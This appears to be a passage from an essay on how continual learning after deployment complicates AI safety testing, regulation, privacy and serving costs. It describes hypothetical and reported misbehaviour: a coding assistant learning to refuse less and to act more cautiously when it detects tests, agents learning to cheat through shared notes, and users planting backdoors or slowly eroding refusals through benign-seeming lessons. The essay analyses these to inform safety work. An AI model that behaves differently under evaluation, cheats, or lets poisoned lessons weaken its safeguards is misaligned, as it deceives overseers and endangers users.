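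The proof weakens some of the evidence Byrnes gave in March, when he cited reports that models get confused by sufficiently new work and fall back on familiar ideas. The proof doesn't test his main claim, though, because the training data covered the problem's field thoroughly. Alpöge also guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

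The evidence from mathematics is weak support for either side when a job has no checker. Patel's editors have such a job, because no program can certify that a clip will hold an audience. In February, Amodei had already said that he was very confident about tasks with a checkable answer and slightly less confident about others, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

### When the tested model is no longer the one in use

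If developers find a reliable way to update a model's weights while people use it, they will still need to test and align the model. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for doing this assume a single model that doesn't change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes what could go wrong if CodeBot, its imaginary coding assistant, passed its safety tests and then kept learning from its users.

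Over six months of continued learning, CodeBot might learn about attack techniques from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. It might also start refusing less. Suppose 1,000 users object to a refusal, and 990 have a legitimate purpose while ten are planning an attack. If CodeBot gives in, all 1,000 are satisfied. Training on their satisfaction would reward giving in every time, and the feedback wouldn't distinguish the ten attackers from the other users. CodeBot might even learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. More frequent tests wouldn't necessarily solve this, because CodeBot could learn from those too.

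*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares continual learning after deployment to the way jobs can change people. Someone whose pay depends on billable hours may become less honest about the hours they work, and a salesperson may become more manipulative. Before release, developers can remove training tasks that encourage such behaviour, but they have much less control over the tasks customers bring.

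Even a perfect test of a model's answers can't show how further training will change it. Suppose a toy model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and outputs *a* × *b* × *x*. In one copy both weights are 0, and in another *a* is 0 and *b* is 10, so both copies output 0 for every input. Now train each for one step of size 0.1 on an example where *x* is 1 and the right output is 1, with half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for *a* is (output − 1) × *b*, and the gradient for *b* is (output − 1) × *a*. The first copy doesn't change. In the second, *a* rises from 0 to 1, so the output for *x* = 1 rises from 0 to 10. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) conclude that certifying a model requires examining its weights, its update rule or its behaviour after an update.

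Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system develops as well as how it starts out. Testers would put copies through long simulated use, pausing the learning at intervals to measure what had changed. They would then use the results to train monitors that predict how a deployed copy will change. Some changes will be hard to foresee. In one case the paper cites, rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often.

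Passing such tests provides only limited reassurance. If 300 simulated histories all end well, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, which would mean 10,000 failures among a million personal copies. This estimate also assumes that the simulations resemble real use. Small differences between copies may also grow with repeated updates. If each update increased the difference between two copies by 10%, it would be 117 times larger after 50 updates. If each update reduced it by 10%, it would almost disappear. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore recommend update rules that shrink differences, limits on how much a system can learn before it is checked, and automatic rollback when its behaviour becomes hard to predict.

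Notes also change a model's behaviour after testing, so they don't avoid the problem entirely. In Vaid's experiments, agents learned to cheat through a shared record. But people can delete a harmful note, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out.

### Inspections and update limits

Many proposals for AI regulation require safety checks between training and release. Patel thinks it would be a mistake to lock in this requirement now, because there may be no meaningful point between training and release once a model changes every day. If governments want to evaluate AI companies, he suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead.

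Inspections at fixed intervals could still miss many versions of a model, since a company matching Cursor's pace of one release every five hours would release about 437 in a quarter. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests measuring how far a model has moved from the version that evaluators tested and requiring new tests when it passes a limit. It also suggests logging what the model has learned and keeping the parts that learn separate from the parts that encode safe behaviour. It admits that none of these ideas is fully developed. Measuring distance alone can also mislead, since a small change to one weight in the toy model produced a large change in the output.

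Patel's argument is a good reason not to rely only on pre-release tests, but a weaker reason to drop or postpone them. Most leading models are still frozen after release, so the models people use are still the ones that were tested. A law could require tests before release and again after substantial changes.

Competition might make companies less careful. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it until June. If models learned mainly from use, those four months would put the company behind a rival that released earlier, so companies would feel pressure to shorten their testing. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is more optimistic about public releases. It considers companies somewhat unlikely to release models whose updates are both unlimited and unreadable, at least if safer versions can do most jobs. It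 expects companies to keep such models mainly for internal use and release tested snapshots.

Learning during use could also make models safer. If a model behaves badly in a new situation, developers could correct it quickly through training instead of adding another instruction. They could also mix examples of good behaviour into every update to preserve that behaviour, much as replay preserves old skills.

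### Hostile lessons and private data

If a model learns from everyone, a hostile user can try to teach it something harmful. Patel asks how developers would stop users from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine an attacker who asks for a long series of harmless-looking chemistry lessons that gradually weaken the model's refusals. Such material is harder to catch when it is spread over hundreds of ordinary conversations than when a customer submits it as a training dataset, which the company can screen in full before training.

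A company could give each customer a separate set of weights, so that a hostile customer would damage only their own copy. But then a useful correction from one customer would not help the others. The company could also screen the lessons before pooling them and discard any update that fails a test, though this stops only attacks that the screening can recognise.

Privacy involves a similar trade-off. A reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning* objected that businesses can't allow developers to train on all their internal work, and that many individuals don't want it either. HunterJay replied that notes avoid this because the information never enters the weights. The business can keep its files and give them to the next model. Giving each business its own copy of the weights would also keep its data away from other customers, but removing one document's influence from that copy would still be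 difficult.

Patel expects companies to push hard for access to this data. They might subsidise customers who let the model learn from their work, or reserve their best models for those who agree. Customers would also find it harder to leave. A programmer can now start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's. Once a model had months of experience in its weights, switching would be like replacing an experienced employee with a new one. Switching would be much easier if that experience were kept in notes that another model could read.

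### The cost of many copies

Separate weights are also expensive to run. A chip has to read the weights from memory to produce each token, and one read can serve many users at once if they share the same weights. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it is producing more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A large company with its own weights might have enough employees and agents to reach that number. A single user with separate weights might get less than a hundredth as much text from the same hardware.

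That estimate assumes that every weight is different for every customer. Adapters need much less storage, because customers share the original weights and each needs only a small addition. For a model with a trillion weights, an adapter with 0.4% as many would have four billion, which take up 4 gigabytes at one byte each.

One reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning* calculated that, at typical chip prices, $10 pays for reading about 85 gigabytes from memory once per token for a million tokens. At that rate, reading a 4-gigabyte adapter would add about 47 cents per million tokens. This estimate excludes the cost of keeping the adapter in memory, but it suggests that personal adapters could be affordable. It is unclear whether an adapter that small could hold six months of experience, since models tend to learn less through small adapters than through full training.

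An adapter also works only with the model it was trained with, so the developer would have to retrain every customer's adapter for each new model, whereas it could reuse notes as they are.

HunterJay points out that the difference between the two approaches shrinks as updates become more frequent. If the time between new models fell from 50 days to a day or an hour, and each model inherited the notes, the result would work much like a model that learns continuously. A longer interval leaves more time for testing. A company that updates once a week can test every version thoroughly, but a correction may take a week to reach the weights, and the model would have to rely on a note until then.
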